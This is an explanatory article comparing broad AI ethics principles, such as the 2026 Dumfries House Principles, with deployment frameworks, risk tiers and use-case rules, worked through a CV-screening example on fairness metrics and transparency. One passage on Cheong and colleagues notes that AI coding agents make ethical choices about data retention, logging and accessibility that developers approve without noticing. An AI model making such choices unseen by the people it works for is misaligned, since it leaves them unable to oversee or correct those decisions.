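# Broad AI principles compared with detailed deployment frameworks and risk tiers

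## What are AI principles, and what are the more detailed alternatives?

AI principles are short, general statements of the values that artificial intelligence should respect. A typical principle is that AI should be fair, safe or transparent, but it doesn't specify what a company or public office must do to make it so. Governments, companies, professional bodies and charities have issued hundreds of sets of principles since about 2016. More detailed alternatives include step-by-step frameworks for organisations that deploy AI, schemes that sort AI systems into tiers of risk, and laws about a single use of AI, such as hiring. People who work on AI policy disagree about how much each kind of document achieves, and about whether broad principles achieve anything at all.

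### The Dumfries House Principles

On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts private discussions among leaders, published the Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence. The work began in September, when King Charles III invited AI executives and officials to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland. *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the guests included Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, OpenAI's finance chief, the UK's AI minister and people from Anthropic. The foundation then worked out the wording with participants in confidential talks. Its announcement, *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (Ditchley Foundation, 2026), lists contributors from companies including Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon, and from government,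 universities and charities.

The result runs to five pages under ten headlines. The drafters call AI "an essential engine of human progress" and add that "prudence at the frontier is common sense". They want it to serve people and the natural world. It should be "safe, honest, and transparent by design", and human accountability must hold "where stakes are ultimate". Other headlines concern unaccountable power, the fair sharing of benefits and burdens, work, and education. *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026), an explainer from the news site Thesis9, includes all ten and describes most of them as broad statements that few people would dispute.

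The drafters put a set of more definite "practical implications" under each headline. Under accountability, people should be able to appeal to a human when AI has a part in the most consequential decisions in areas such as health, justice, education and security, according to Thesis9, which cites Politico's reporting. Faisal describes a stricter demand, that decisions to kill, to convict, or to deny someone care or freedom must stay with a human. This is stricter because a right of appeal still lets the machine decide and brings in a person only when somebody objects.

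The principles are not binding. The foundation states that its aim is "not to prescribe a regulatory system", and it has set up no body to check on the companies and no penalty for ignoring the text. Sources differ on how far the companies have committed themselves even morally. Thesis9 writes that they "have put their names to" the principles, but Faisal notes that the document has no list of signatories, and the foundation's announcement says only that people from the firms contributed. Contributing is a weaker commitment than signing, though a company that praised the text in public could still be embarrassed if it were caught acting against it.

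Hassabis welcomed the initiative because it "looks beyond regulation" to questions about the values people want to live by, as The Straits Times reported in *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, also welcomed the principles, but with reservations. By Thesis9's account, Russell argued to the BBC that AI companies can no longer behave as if the decisions were theirs alone. His reasons were the latest cyber-attacks and the prospect that AI may before long weaken the encryption on which online security depends. In 2024 he had called for AI safety standards as rigorous as those in aviation, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power, according to *AI Governance Day*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations' telecommunications agency. In those industries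 a manufacturer has to satisfy detailed requirements, and a regulator can keep the product off the market if it fails. The Dumfries House text lacks both the detail and the compulsion, and a framework can have one without the other.

### Where the principles came from and what they have in common

Other groups had written AI principles before the King's guests did. In January 2017 AI researchers meeting at Asilomar in California drew up 23 principles, which the state's legislature endorsed the following year in a resolution (reproduced on LegiScan). In 2019 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five principles for trustworthy AI. The same year the European Union's High-Level Expert Group on AI, a 52-member panel appointed by the European Commission, published guidelines with seven requirements. UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of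 Artificial Intelligence in November 2021.

In *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) collected 84 documents and grouped their recurring ethical themes under eleven principles.

| Principle | Documents that mention it, out of 84 |
|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 |
| Justice and fairness | 68 |
| Non-maleficence (doing no harm) | 60 |
| Responsibility | 60 |
| Privacy | 47 |
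| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 |
| Trust | 28 |
| Sustainability | 14 |
| Dignity | 13 |
| Solidarity | 6 |

No principle appeared in all 84 documents. In *Worldwide AI Ethics*, Corrêa and colleagues (2023) repeated the analysis in finer detail with 200 documents and found at least 17 recurring principles, with transparency again the most common.

These counts partly reflect drafters borrowing from one another, so they are weaker evidence of consensus than they would be if the documents had been written independently. For example, the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles*, an Australian compilation, includes the list from Brazil's national AI strategy: inclusive growth, human-centred values, transparency, robustness and accountability. The wording is almost identical to that of the OECD's five principles. *Advancing Trustworthy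 Artificial Intelligence*, a study concerned with safety-critical systems, takes the overlap between the EU guidelines, the OECD's principles and the British approach as a sign of a mature understanding, but concedes that organisations still struggle to put the principles into daily practice.

Jobin and colleagues found that even when the documents named the same principle, they disagreed about what it means, why it matters, who it applies to and how to put it into practice. For example, *A Compilation Ethical Themes and Principles of AI in Recent Publications*, a chapter in a university textbook, uses "freedom" to cover the freedom to flourish, to withdraw consent and to use the technology one prefers, as well as freedom from experimentation, manipulation and surveillance. A document that mentions any of these would count towards the total for freedom, although a company could respect the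 freedom to flourish and ignore freedom from surveillance.

Governments still write principles. The Digital Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body, issued its own set in June 2025 because, according to DCO (2025), countries are adopting different models of regulation and commonly agreed principles can bridge the differences. On this view the breadth is deliberate, since states that would never accept one another's laws may still accept the same short list of values.

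### Four levels of detail

Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, said at the launch of the Dumfries House Principles that it was up to engineers to turn them into responsible practice. In the Ditchley Foundation's announcement, he says this involves being clear about who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, testing and monitoring the system as it changes, and being able to step in when something goes wrong. His list is more specific than most of the principles' headlines. Documents about AI vary widely in how specific they are, and four kinds are worth distinguishing.

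- A *principle* states a value without saying what to do in a given case. The Asilomar list has this one: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why."
- A *deployment framework* sets out steps, roles, questions or controls for an organisation that builds or uses an AI system. One step in the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023, is in substance: evaluate the system for fairness and bias, and document the results.
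- A *risk tier* is a class to which a lawmaker or a company assigns a system by its expected harm, with duties that grow from class to class. The EU AI Act supplies an example: a system intended for recruiting or selecting people is high-risk.
- A *use-case rule* names one use of AI and fixes what is required or forbidden for it. New York City's Local Law 144 has such a rule: an employer may not screen candidates with an automated tool unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year.

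A document's label doesn't reliably show how detailed it is. The Ditchley Foundation describes its ten principles as "a framework", though they contain few steps that an organisation could follow. *AI Principles*, from the Centre for Digital Public Services in Wales, is more specific than its title suggests. Its first item is to create a mandatory internal list of who is using what, and another is to make basic AI training mandatory. An official can complete these tasks and tick them off, which nobody can do with a broad principle such as "fairness".

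A single document can also contain several levels of detail. The Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning has written nine principles for teams that deploy AI systems, and each comes with the ways it tends to fail and the controls meant to prevent this. The principle on human oversight begins with a general commitment to assess the consequences of wrong outputs. Its list of failures includes "review in name only", where a person formally approves the machine's outputs without really examining them. Its controls begin to form a deployment framework. One requires the team to carry out an impact assessment, a structured study of whom a system may harm and how, before it automates anything.

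### Detail is not the same as legal force

A text's level of detail does not determine whether it is legally binding, although broad texts are often voluntary and detailed ones are often law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to process personal data "lawfully, fairly and in a transparent manner". That wording is as broad as anything in the Dumfries House text, yet a regulator can fine a company up to €20 million, or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher, for breaking it. NIST's framework contains long lists of things to do, but an American company may ignore all of them. ISO/IEC 42001, an international technical standard for managing AI inside an organisation, is also voluntary unless a customer writes it into a contract.

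| | Voluntary | Legally binding |
|---|---|---|
| Broad wording | Dumfries House Principles; Asilomar AI Principles | The GDPR's requirement of fair and transparent processing |
| Detailed wording | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework; ISO/IEC 42001 | New York City's Local Law 144 |

A principle can move from a non-binding document into law with little change in wording. Brazil's national strategy listed transparency and accountability as aims. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's summary, a May 2023 bill included both and attached "full reparation for damage" to accountability. The wording is about as broad as before, but if such a bill becomes law, an injured person can rely on it in court.

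One paragraph of the guiding principles for advanced AI that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 covers both binding obligations and voluntary guidelines. According to the text, which Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications publishes, states "must abide by" their obligations under human rights law, while private companies' activities "should be in line with" international frameworks. Treaties already bind the states, but companies are being asked to follow guidelines that no court enforces against them directly.

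Critics often complain that AI principles are both vague and unenforced, but these problems need different remedies. A large fine for unfairness would enforce a principle without clarifying what fairness requires of a company. Detailed voluntary guidance might clarify this for a company that wanted to know, but other companies could ignore it.

### An employer and a CV-screening tool

To compare these instruments, suppose an employer has 1,000 applications for a trainee scheme and is considering a tool that scores each CV from 0 to 100 and shortlists everyone above a cut-off. The software company that developed the tool is its *provider*. The employer, which would use it in its own work, is the *deployer*. The provider knows what data the tool was trained on, and the deployer knows the job and the applicants, so each has information the other needs.

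The employer has to decide which errors it will accept. Suppose 200 of the applicants could do the job well, 100 men and 100 women. With the cut-off at 70, the tool shortlists 150 people, including 120 of the suitable applicants, and rejects the other 80. With the cut-off at 55, it shortlists 300 people and rejects only 30 suitable applicants, but recruiters have to interview 130 unsuitable people instead of 30. The errors may also affect men and women unequally. If the 80 suitable people rejected at the higher cut-off are 32 men and 48 women, a suitable woman is one and a half times as likely to be rejected as a suitable man. A real employer would have trouble getting these numbers, because it rarely finds out how the people it rejected would have performed.

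It must also decide what to tell applicants. It could tell them before they apply that software will score their CVs, or only afterwards, or only if they ask. It could also explain what the score depends on, which would help applicants spot mistakes, such as a qualification the tool failed to recognise, but would also help others tailor their CVs to the tool.

The employer must then decide whether anyone reviews the rejections. At the higher cut-off there are 850, and a recruiter who spent three minutes on each would need more than 42 hours, which is much of the time the tool was supposed to save. The employer could instead review a random sample, or only the cases in which an applicant complains. It must also decide whether the reviewer sees the score before reading the CV, and whether the reviewer may overrule it. The Dumfries House Principles help a little by providing for appeal to a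 human being, but Thesis 9 does not mention hiring among its areas, and its words "such as" leave it unclear whether a rejected trainee applicant could appeal.

Finally, the employer needs to know what would make it stop using the tool, such as a widening gap between men and women on the shortlist, a run of successful complaints, or an update from the provider that changes the scores. Someone must have the authority to switch the tool off during a recruitment round, and must then decide whether to reopen applications it has already rejected.

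## Can a broad principle settle a concrete deployment decision?

An employer can adopt the principle that AI should be fair and still not know whether to set the cut-off on its CV-screening tool at 55 or 70. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) gives an influential explanation for such gaps, based partly on the people who have to carry out the principles and partly on the meaning of words like "fair".

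### Mittelstadt's comparison with medicine

Many sets of AI principles resemble the four principles of medical ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence and justice. Doctors and hospital ethics committees have used these for decades. Mittelstadt thinks the comparison is a misleading reason to expect principles to guide AI developers too, because medicine has four things that AI development lacks.

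Doctors disagree about treatment, but they share a common aim, the patient's health, and have a fiduciary duty to put the patient's interests first. AI development has no equivalent of the patient, and companies owe their main fiduciary duty to shareholders. The provider of a CV tool wants sales, the employer wants a cheap shortlist and the applicants want jobs, so when they disagree about fairness, they do so as competitors. Hospitals also have budgets to balance, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation stops them from doing so at the expense of patients' health.

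Medicine also has a long professional history. The American Medical Association wrote its first code of ethics in 1847, and the profession has revised its standards many times since, often after scandals. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated. This history has given doctors a detailed account of what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many disciplines, and the codes of two of their largest professional associations, the ACM and the IEEE, are short and abstract. Developers may also never meet the people their work harms, such as a job applicant whom a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects.

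Third, medicine has proven methods for turning principles into practice. Ethics committees, licensing boards and professional societies assess hard cases, and later practitioners can rely on the results. Researchers have developed ways to incorporate values into software design, but they have tried them mostly in universities, without product deadlines. Finally, medicine has sanctions. A negligent doctor can lose the licence to practise, and the patient can sue. Most countries don't require software engineers to have a licence, so an engineer expelled by the ACM can keep working.

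The last of these contrasts is weaker than it was in 2019. The EU has since passed the AI Act, and New York City a bias-audit law for hiring tools, so some developers and deployers now face penalties. Mittelstadt allowed for this when he wrote that a principled approach could count as a success if regulation established clear duties towards users. But three of the four contrasts (aims, history and sanctions) mostly concern whether developers will act on a principle. Even if a country licensed every developer and prosecuted the negligent ones, developers would still have to work out what "be fair" requires.

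Mittelstadt classes fairness and dignity as *essentially contested concepts*, the philosopher W. B. Gallie's term for concepts whose proper meaning people dispute because they hold different political and philosophical beliefs. A dictionary can't end such a dispute, because each side already understands the word and has good reasons for its own reading. Two readings of "fair" can therefore lead to different requirements for the same CV tool, and people who agreed on the word may not discover this until someone tries to build or buy the tool.

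He also claims that agreement on a principle does not extend to the norms people derive from it. Suppose everyone in an industry accepts that hiring tools should be fair. One company concludes that it should shortlist the same proportion of men and women. Another concludes that it should ignore sex and shortlist the highest-scoring applicants. If the agreement justified the first company's rule, it would also justify the second's, but the two rules conflict. Each company therefore needs a separate argument for its rule. Likewise, most sets of AI principles mention fairness, but this does not support any particular way of measuring it.

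### Conflicts between principles

Even clear principles may conflict. Whittlestone, Nyrup and colleagues (2019) centre their critique on these conflicts in *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics*. They discuss a British House of Lords committee's principle that nobody should deploy an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life unless the system can give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Some medical systems diagnose certain conditions more accurately than doctors but can't fully explain how. A hospital that followed the committee's principle would have to give up a tool that could save lives, even if every patient preferred accuracy to an explanation.

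Whittlestone and colleagues distinguish two kinds of conflict between values. In a strict trade-off, more of one value always means less of another, and someone has to choose. A contingent tension exists because of current technology or institutions, and research or a better procedure might remove it. An organisation that wants to deploy a system today may have to choose in either case, but if the tension is contingent, it can also wait.

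Broad wording attracts agreement because it commits people to very little. Almost everyone can endorse AI "for the benefit of humanity", for example. With a more specific pledge, such as not developing autonomous weapons, a company can tell whether it is keeping its word, and outsiders can hold it accountable. But that pledge applies to only one sector, and many people reject it.

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, is harsher, calling AI principles meaningless, isolated and toothless. By "meaningless" he means much the same as Mittelstadt, but adds that a company can pick whichever definition of fairness suits a product it has already designed. He calls the principles isolated because computing degrees include little ethics and technology companies have often tolerated sexism and racism, so people in the industry disregard codes of ethics. He calls them toothless because nobody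 enforces them. In 2019, for example, Google announced an outside council to review its projects against its AI principles, but gave it no power to stop any of them. Experiments on codes of ethics also partly support Munn's view.

Munn also argues that principles are dangerous because they draw money and expertise away from better work. He doesn't estimate how much, and some of his alternatives seem to be more detailed versions of the same project. He recommends auditing systems, documenting datasets and reporting a model's accuracy for different groups, and he says this work aims for transparency and accountability, which are both common AI principles. His evidence counts against organisations that write principles and do nothing more, but an organisation that also did the auditing he recommends would be acting on principles he calls useless.

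### Is the CV-screening tool fair?

An example shows how much "be fair" leaves open. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to the employer, and 500 in A and 200 in B are qualified. The tool shortlists 80% of the qualified applicants in each group, and 80% of the people it shortlists from each group are qualified.

In group A, the tool shortlists 80% of the 500 qualified applicants, or 400 people. They make up 80% of the group's shortlist, so the shortlist has 400 ÷ 0.8 = 500 names. The other 100 are 20% of the group's 500 unqualified applicants. In group B, the tool shortlists 80% of the 200 qualified applicants, or 160 people, so the shortlist has 160 ÷ 0.8 = 200 names. The other 40 are 5% of the group's 800 unqualified applicants.

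| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qualified applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants on the shortlist | 400 (80%) | 160 (80%) |
| Total on the shortlist | 500 | 200 |
| Share of the shortlist that is qualified | 80% | 80% |
| Unqualified applicants on the shortlist | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

The *impact ratio*, the selection rate of one group divided by that of the most-selected group, is 20 ÷ 50 = 0.4. New York City's law requires employers to publish this figure. The provider could advertise the tool as fair because qualified applicants are equally likely to be shortlisted in either group, and shortlisted applicants are equally likely to be qualified. A rejected applicant from group B could use equally correct figures to call it unfair, because people in A are two and a half times as likely to be shortlisted,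 and unqualified people in A are four times as likely as unqualified people in B.

Better engineering would not necessarily remove the conflict. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, set out an identity that holds for any tool that sorts people into two classes:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

In the hiring case, p is the share of a group's applicants who are qualified. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of the group's shortlisted applicants who are qualified. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of the group's qualified applicants whom the tool does not shortlist. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of the group's unqualified applicants whom the tool shortlists.

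The identity follows from counting applicants. In a group of N, the tool shortlists N × p × (1 − FNR) qualified people. It also shortlists (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people for each qualified one, which in the example is 0.2/0.8, or one unqualified person for every four qualified. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of unqualified people on the shortlist. Dividing that by the total number of unqualified applicants, N × (1 − p), gives the false positive rate, which is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

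The last two factors are the same for both groups, because the tool is equally good at finding qualified people in each and its shortlists are equally reliable. Only p/(1 − p) differs. It is four times as large for A, so A's false positive rate must also be four times as large. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) makes the general point that a tool must have unequal false positive rates if it finds qualified people at equal rates in both groups and its shortlists are equally reliable, but the groups differ in their share of qualified people. The exceptions are a tool that never shortlists an unqualified person and one that never finds a qualified one.

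The employer could try to equalise the errors by using a different cut-off for each group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) has an example in which half of group A and 30% of group B belong to the class that the tool is looking for. With the same cut-off for everyone, the false positive rates are 26.7% for A and 9.3% for B, and the false negative rates are 28.2% for A and 52.6% for B. Lowering the cut-off for B alone brings its false positive rate to 26.9% and its false negative rate to 26.6%, close to A's rates. But only about 54% of the people selected from B would then belong to the class, compared with 73% in A, as follows from Chouldechova's identity. An American employer could not do this openly by race or sex, because federal law forbids using different cut-offs for those groups on employment tests.

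Equal selection rates also have a drawback. To keep 700 people on the shortlist and raise the impact ratio to 1, the employer would take 350 from each group. Even with a perfect tool, it would have to leave out 150 qualified people from A and include 150 unqualified people from B.

The employer can't choose between these measures by appealing to the traditional idea that fairness means treating like cases alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that this maxim supports both. If "alike" means equally qualified, the tool should make errors at the same rate in both groups. If it means having the same score, people with the same score should be equally likely to be qualified, whichever group they belong to.

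Philosophers who have proposed more exact criteria also disagree. According to the encyclopedia, Brian Hedden thinks a score must carry the same evidential weight whichever group a person belongs to. The CV tool comes close to meeting this criterion, since a place on the shortlist means an 80% chance of being qualified in both groups. Benjamin Eva requires a group's average score to match its real rate. If a place on the shortlist counts as 1 and a rejection as 0, the averages are 0.5 and 0.2, exactly the shares of qualified people. On Eva's criterion, then, the impact ratio of 0.4 is not a defect, and the employer would introduce unfairness by raising it to 1. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* uses hiring to argue against views like Hedden's. It argues that when people make hiring decisions without an algorithm, we don't usually think a difference in what a score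 means is enough to show unfair bias.

Chouldechova notes that equal selection rates suit employment and admissions, where the law or an organisation's policy may call for them. Someone might also favour them on the grounds that group B has fewer qualified applicants only because of worse schools, so the employer would be passing on an earlier injustice however accurate the tool. People on both sides could accept every number in the table and still disagree about what an employer owes to people whom others have treated badly. Appealing to fairness cannot settle this, because each side is using the word "fair" correctly by its own standard.

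What an error does to people also matters. Chouldechova studied COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The company behind COMPAS answered that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the two kinds of equality could not both hold. In court, a false positive can take away an innocent person's freedom. In hiring, it means an interview for somebody who won't get the job, and a false negative usually does applicants more harm. A person could therefore hold the same principle of fairness in both settings, yet insist on equal false positive rates in court and care much less about them in recruitment.

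Some critics think choosing a fairness measure is the wrong task. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, proposes moving from "formal" fairness, which concerns mathematical definitions, to "substantive" fairness. An employer that took this advice might ask why group B has so few qualified applicants, and whether a trainee scheme needs to demand those qualifications. Chatham House, a British policy institute, likewise denies that testable metrics can capture fairness. If these critics are right, the employer must also decide how far its responsibility extends beyond the shortlist.

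The principle of fairness can still settle some decisions. If a tool took ten points off every CV with a woman's name on it, it would be unfair on every serious account of fairness, and the employer could reject it on principle. But agreement about extreme cases does little to resolve harder ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Bioethics* notes that slavery is wrong under practically every ethical theory, yet this doesn't help philosophers agree on access to health care or assisted suicide. Employers are more likely to be offered a tool like the one in the table than one that openly penalises women.

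### How much should the employer tell applicants?

Transparency conflicts with another aim, because an employer that explains its scoring also makes the tool easier to game. *Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem with chatbots that restrict what vulnerable users can discuss in order to protect them. Users learn which personal disclosures trigger the restrictions.

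Suppose the employer uses the higher cut-off of 70 from the earlier example and shortlists 150 people, of whom 120 are suitable. It then announces that naming a certain software package adds ten points. Ten suitable applicants with scores in the 60s, who have used the package but hadn't thought to mention it, now reach the shortlist. So do 50 unsuitable applicants who have never used it. The shortlist grows to 210 people, of whom 130 are suitable, and the suitable share falls from 80% to 62%. "Be transparent" is a reason to make the announcement and "be accurate" is a reason not to, but neither principle determines how many wasted interviews are acceptable for each additional suitable candidate.

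Much of this conflict is contingent, in Whittlestone and colleagues' sense. The employer could tell applicants that software will score their CVs without giving anyone an advantage. It could also show each applicant which qualifications the tool had recognised, so they could correct mistakes. Neither step requires publishing the points, which would invite gaming. If the employer asked for proof of the claim on the CV, or replaced it with a short test, it could publish the points with less risk. But a test costs money and takes applicants' time, and an employer recruiting this month may not have one ready.

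The word "transparent" also doesn't specify who must be informed. The EU AI Act treats the audiences separately. A provider of a high-risk system must give the deployer instructions for using it, and a person affected by certain decisions may ask the deployer for an explanation. The explanation may not help much. Chatham House warns that even expert users can fail to understand explanations from systems that their makers advertise as explainable. An applicant who receives a correct list of 200 weighted factors may still not know why the tool rejected their application.

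### Specification and balancing

Defenders of principles can reply that applying them was always meant to take further work. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* made the four principles of medical ethics famous, treat each one as binding unless it conflicts with an equal or stronger obligation. *Ethical analysis in HTA of complex health interventions*, a guide for people who evaluate medical technologies, explains that users of this approach have to specify the principles and balance them. Specifying a principle means stating what it requires, of whom and in what circumstances. Balancing means deciding which of two conflicting principles carries more weight in a given case.

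*Compassionate Principlism* quotes Beauchamp and Childress's example of balancing. A physician has promised to take her son to the library, but a patient needs her to stay late. She asks how urgent the trip is, whether they could go later and whether a colleague could take over. If the patient will probably die without her, she stays. Beauchamp and Childress use balancing mainly for single cases like this and specification for policies. The philosopher Henry Richardson, who developed specification in a 1990 article, thinks it can replace balancing. People would revise one or both of the conflicting principles until they know what to do, instead of weighing them against each other every time.

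The employer could specify fairness in two rules that a recruiter can follow without a theory of fairness. First, the share of qualified applicants the tool finds must differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. Second, if any group's selection rate is less than half the highest, recruiters must read 100 of that group's rejected CVs, chosen at random. The tool in the table meets the first rule because it finds 80% of qualified applicants in both groups, but it triggers the second because its impact ratio is 0.4.

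Clinicians also rarely decide a case by citing a high-level principle, by Mittelstadt's own account. They follow hospital policies that already incorporate the principles, or they look to precedents. *Theory and Bioethics* notes that an ethicist advising on a real patient has to help reach a decision in real time and tends to avoid high theory. *Engage?*, a paper for clinicians who must decide whether to continue someone's care, presents the four principles as a starting point for discussion and turns them into questions. These include whether the person has the capacity to decide about accepting care, whether the benefit is in proportion to the harm, and whether the care is a fair use of resources.

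This reply still means that a broad principle alone does not settle the decision, because people must specify the principle before they can act on it. Whittlestone and colleagues cite Beauchamp and Childress in support of that point. But the reply does answer Munn's charge of uselessness, since an organisation can use a principle to identify the questions it has to settle before it deploys a system. Xu and colleagues likewise treat the critiques as reasons to specify principles rather than abandon them, and they specify seven for emotionally responsive chatbots.

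The reply is weaker against Mittelstadt, because he accepts specification and bases part of his argument on it. The employer chose the figures in its policy of five percentage points, one half and 100 CVs. Another employer could require equal selection rates and claim to be specifying the same principle. Each needs reasons for its version, which is what Mittelstadt meant by saying that justification does not carry over. In medicine, those reasons can be examined by a hospital's committee or a professional body that isn't trying to sell the treatment. But the employer and the provider both benefit if the policy is easy to meet. For this reason, several of Mittelstadt's remedies concern institutions. He recommends independent audits, published case studies from real companies, and licences for the developers of high-risk systems.

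Official guidance doesn't remove the problem either. In *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence*, Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2024) examined guidance that the American and Australian defence establishments published to put their AI principles into practice. They argue that choosing whom to consult, what to audit and which metrics to use means choosing between values. Some of the guidance left those choices to local staff who might have no training in ethics. One American worksheet includes the question of whether tasks have been clearly defined, but gives no criteria for answering it.

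Specification also has a limit in principle. *Principlism, Uncodifiability, and the Problem of Specification* defends the view that no set of rules can fully capture how moral conclusions depend on the facts. Beauchamp and Childress themselves think that no general moral theory has ever produced a complete system of norms for health care. So however carefully the employer writes its policy, some applicant will eventually have a complaint it doesn't cover, and somebody will have to use judgment.

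### When different people specify the same principle

*An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) shows what can happen when a company adopts principles and leaves its business units to specify them. Researchers from Stanford University and the luxury-goods company LVMH spent a year assessing a multinational group with more than 50 largely independent units. The group had a single charter that formally applied to every unit and included principles such as explainability, fairness and privacy. The researchers interviewed staff, collected written answers and read documents about selected AI systems, including ones for recommending products and forecasting sales.

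Some units included fairness metrics when they evaluated a model, and others looked only at its performance. Documentation also varied between units. The group had built tools for measuring fairness and explaining a model's outputs, but the teams lacked a way to apply the charter to a particular system. When they asked which metrics mattered for their own use, they often got no answer.

Mittelstadt's argument predicts this pattern, but the study can't show that broad wording caused it. The group was still developing its central compliance checks, so a unit could also have ignored a precise rule without anyone noticing. Some variation may have been sensible, since a sales forecast raises fewer questions of fairness than a decision about a person. The researchers had no direct access to code or system data and did not test the models, so they could not tell whether the units with fairness metrics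 had fairer systems. They do document that staff in one company, under one charter, did not know what fairness required of them. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) reports the same trouble elsewhere, citing a survey of 100 AI practitioners, most of whom knew about AI ethics but had difficulty applying its principles.

Specification can also happen without anybody intending it. Cheong, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *(No) Separation of Concerns*, point out that AI agents that write software now make ethical choices that look like technical details. An agent that adds a feature also decides how long to keep users' data, whether to write personal data into logs, and whether a blind person's screen reader can handle the new page. If a developer approves the work without noticing these choices, nobody has made them deliberately. In a simpler case, an employer that never changes a CV tool's preset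 cut-off of 70 has accepted the provider's view of which errors matter most, whatever the employer's own principles are.

One response is to have people approve the specification before the system acts. *Principles2Plan* (2025) describes a prototype in which a user and a language model together turn a principle such as beneficence into rules for a robot in a particular setting, so the user can see the resulting rules. Cheong and colleagues recommend that software teams decide in advance which choices an agent must refer to a human, and record who approved what.

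## Do principles change what people and companies do?

A principle that doesn't settle a decision could still influence it. A developer who has just read that software should avoid harm might question a request they would otherwise have carried out. A company that has published its principles might drop a project for fear of looking hypocritical. Researchers have tested the effect on developers in experiments, but to study the effect on companies they have mostly had to rely on asking people who work in technology companies.

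### A code of ethics and eleven dilemmas

For *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States. Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as its lead developer, then faced 11 dilemmas. The researchers adapted most of these from programmers' questions on an online forum, on topics such as collecting user data or being honest with a customer. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which software in the company's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. For each dilemma, participants chose between two actions or answered that they were unsure.

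About half of the participants, chosen at random (29 students and 49 professionals), read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code of ethics. They saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The control group (34 students and 56 professionals) read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Neither students' nor professionals' answers differed significantly between the two groups on any of the 11 dilemmas. In the Volkswagen case, 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics were willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 21 of the 56 in the control group.

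Participants might have skipped the code, so the researchers logged what the students did on the web page. There was still no significant difference after they excluded the two students who had neither opened the full text nor spent at least thirty seconds on the company description. The researchers did not log the professionals' behaviour, for privacy reasons.

This is evidence against the ACM code in particular, but weaker evidence against principles in general, because the control group had also read about "strong ethical standards," which is about as broad as a principle can be. The experiment therefore compared a short, broad appeal with a longer and somewhat more definite one. It could not have detected whether the short appeal had already made everyone more careful, because it had no group whose company description left out ethics.

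The groups were also small. If about half of the participants choose each action, the two groups of students have to differ by roughly 25 percentage points for the difference to be significant in an ordinary statistical test, and the two groups of professionals by roughly 19. McNamara and colleagues rightly used a stricter test, because they were making many comparisons. In the dilemma about user data, 41% of the control group chose one of the two actions, compared with 29% of the people with the code, when students and professionals are combined. That gap could easily be chance, but the experiment was too small to distinguish chance from a real shift of 12 points, which would matter a great deal to a company whose developers make thousands of such choices.

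In some dilemmas, the code had little room to improve participants' choices. For example, 59 of the 63 students chose to stay late at work rather than copy company data onto a personal drive. Participants were also reporting what they would do, without pressure from a deadline, manager or customer, so both groups may behave less well in practice than the results suggest.

Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results. McNamara and colleagues cite several in which people made fewer unethical decisions when they had a code, and two that found no significant effect. They modelled their own experiment on one of those two, a study of business students. Munn's claim that principles are useless therefore has some experimental support, but nobody has shown that codes never work.

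The same experiment also produced a more hopeful result, though an unplanned one. At the end, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised. None of the 19 students who named the Volkswagen scandal had been willing to write the test-evading software, compared with 12 of the other 44. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might make better decisions if they saw the connection between their own choices and notorious cases. An employer could try this by telling its recruiters about Amazon's experimental hiring tool. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned the tool after finding that it marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

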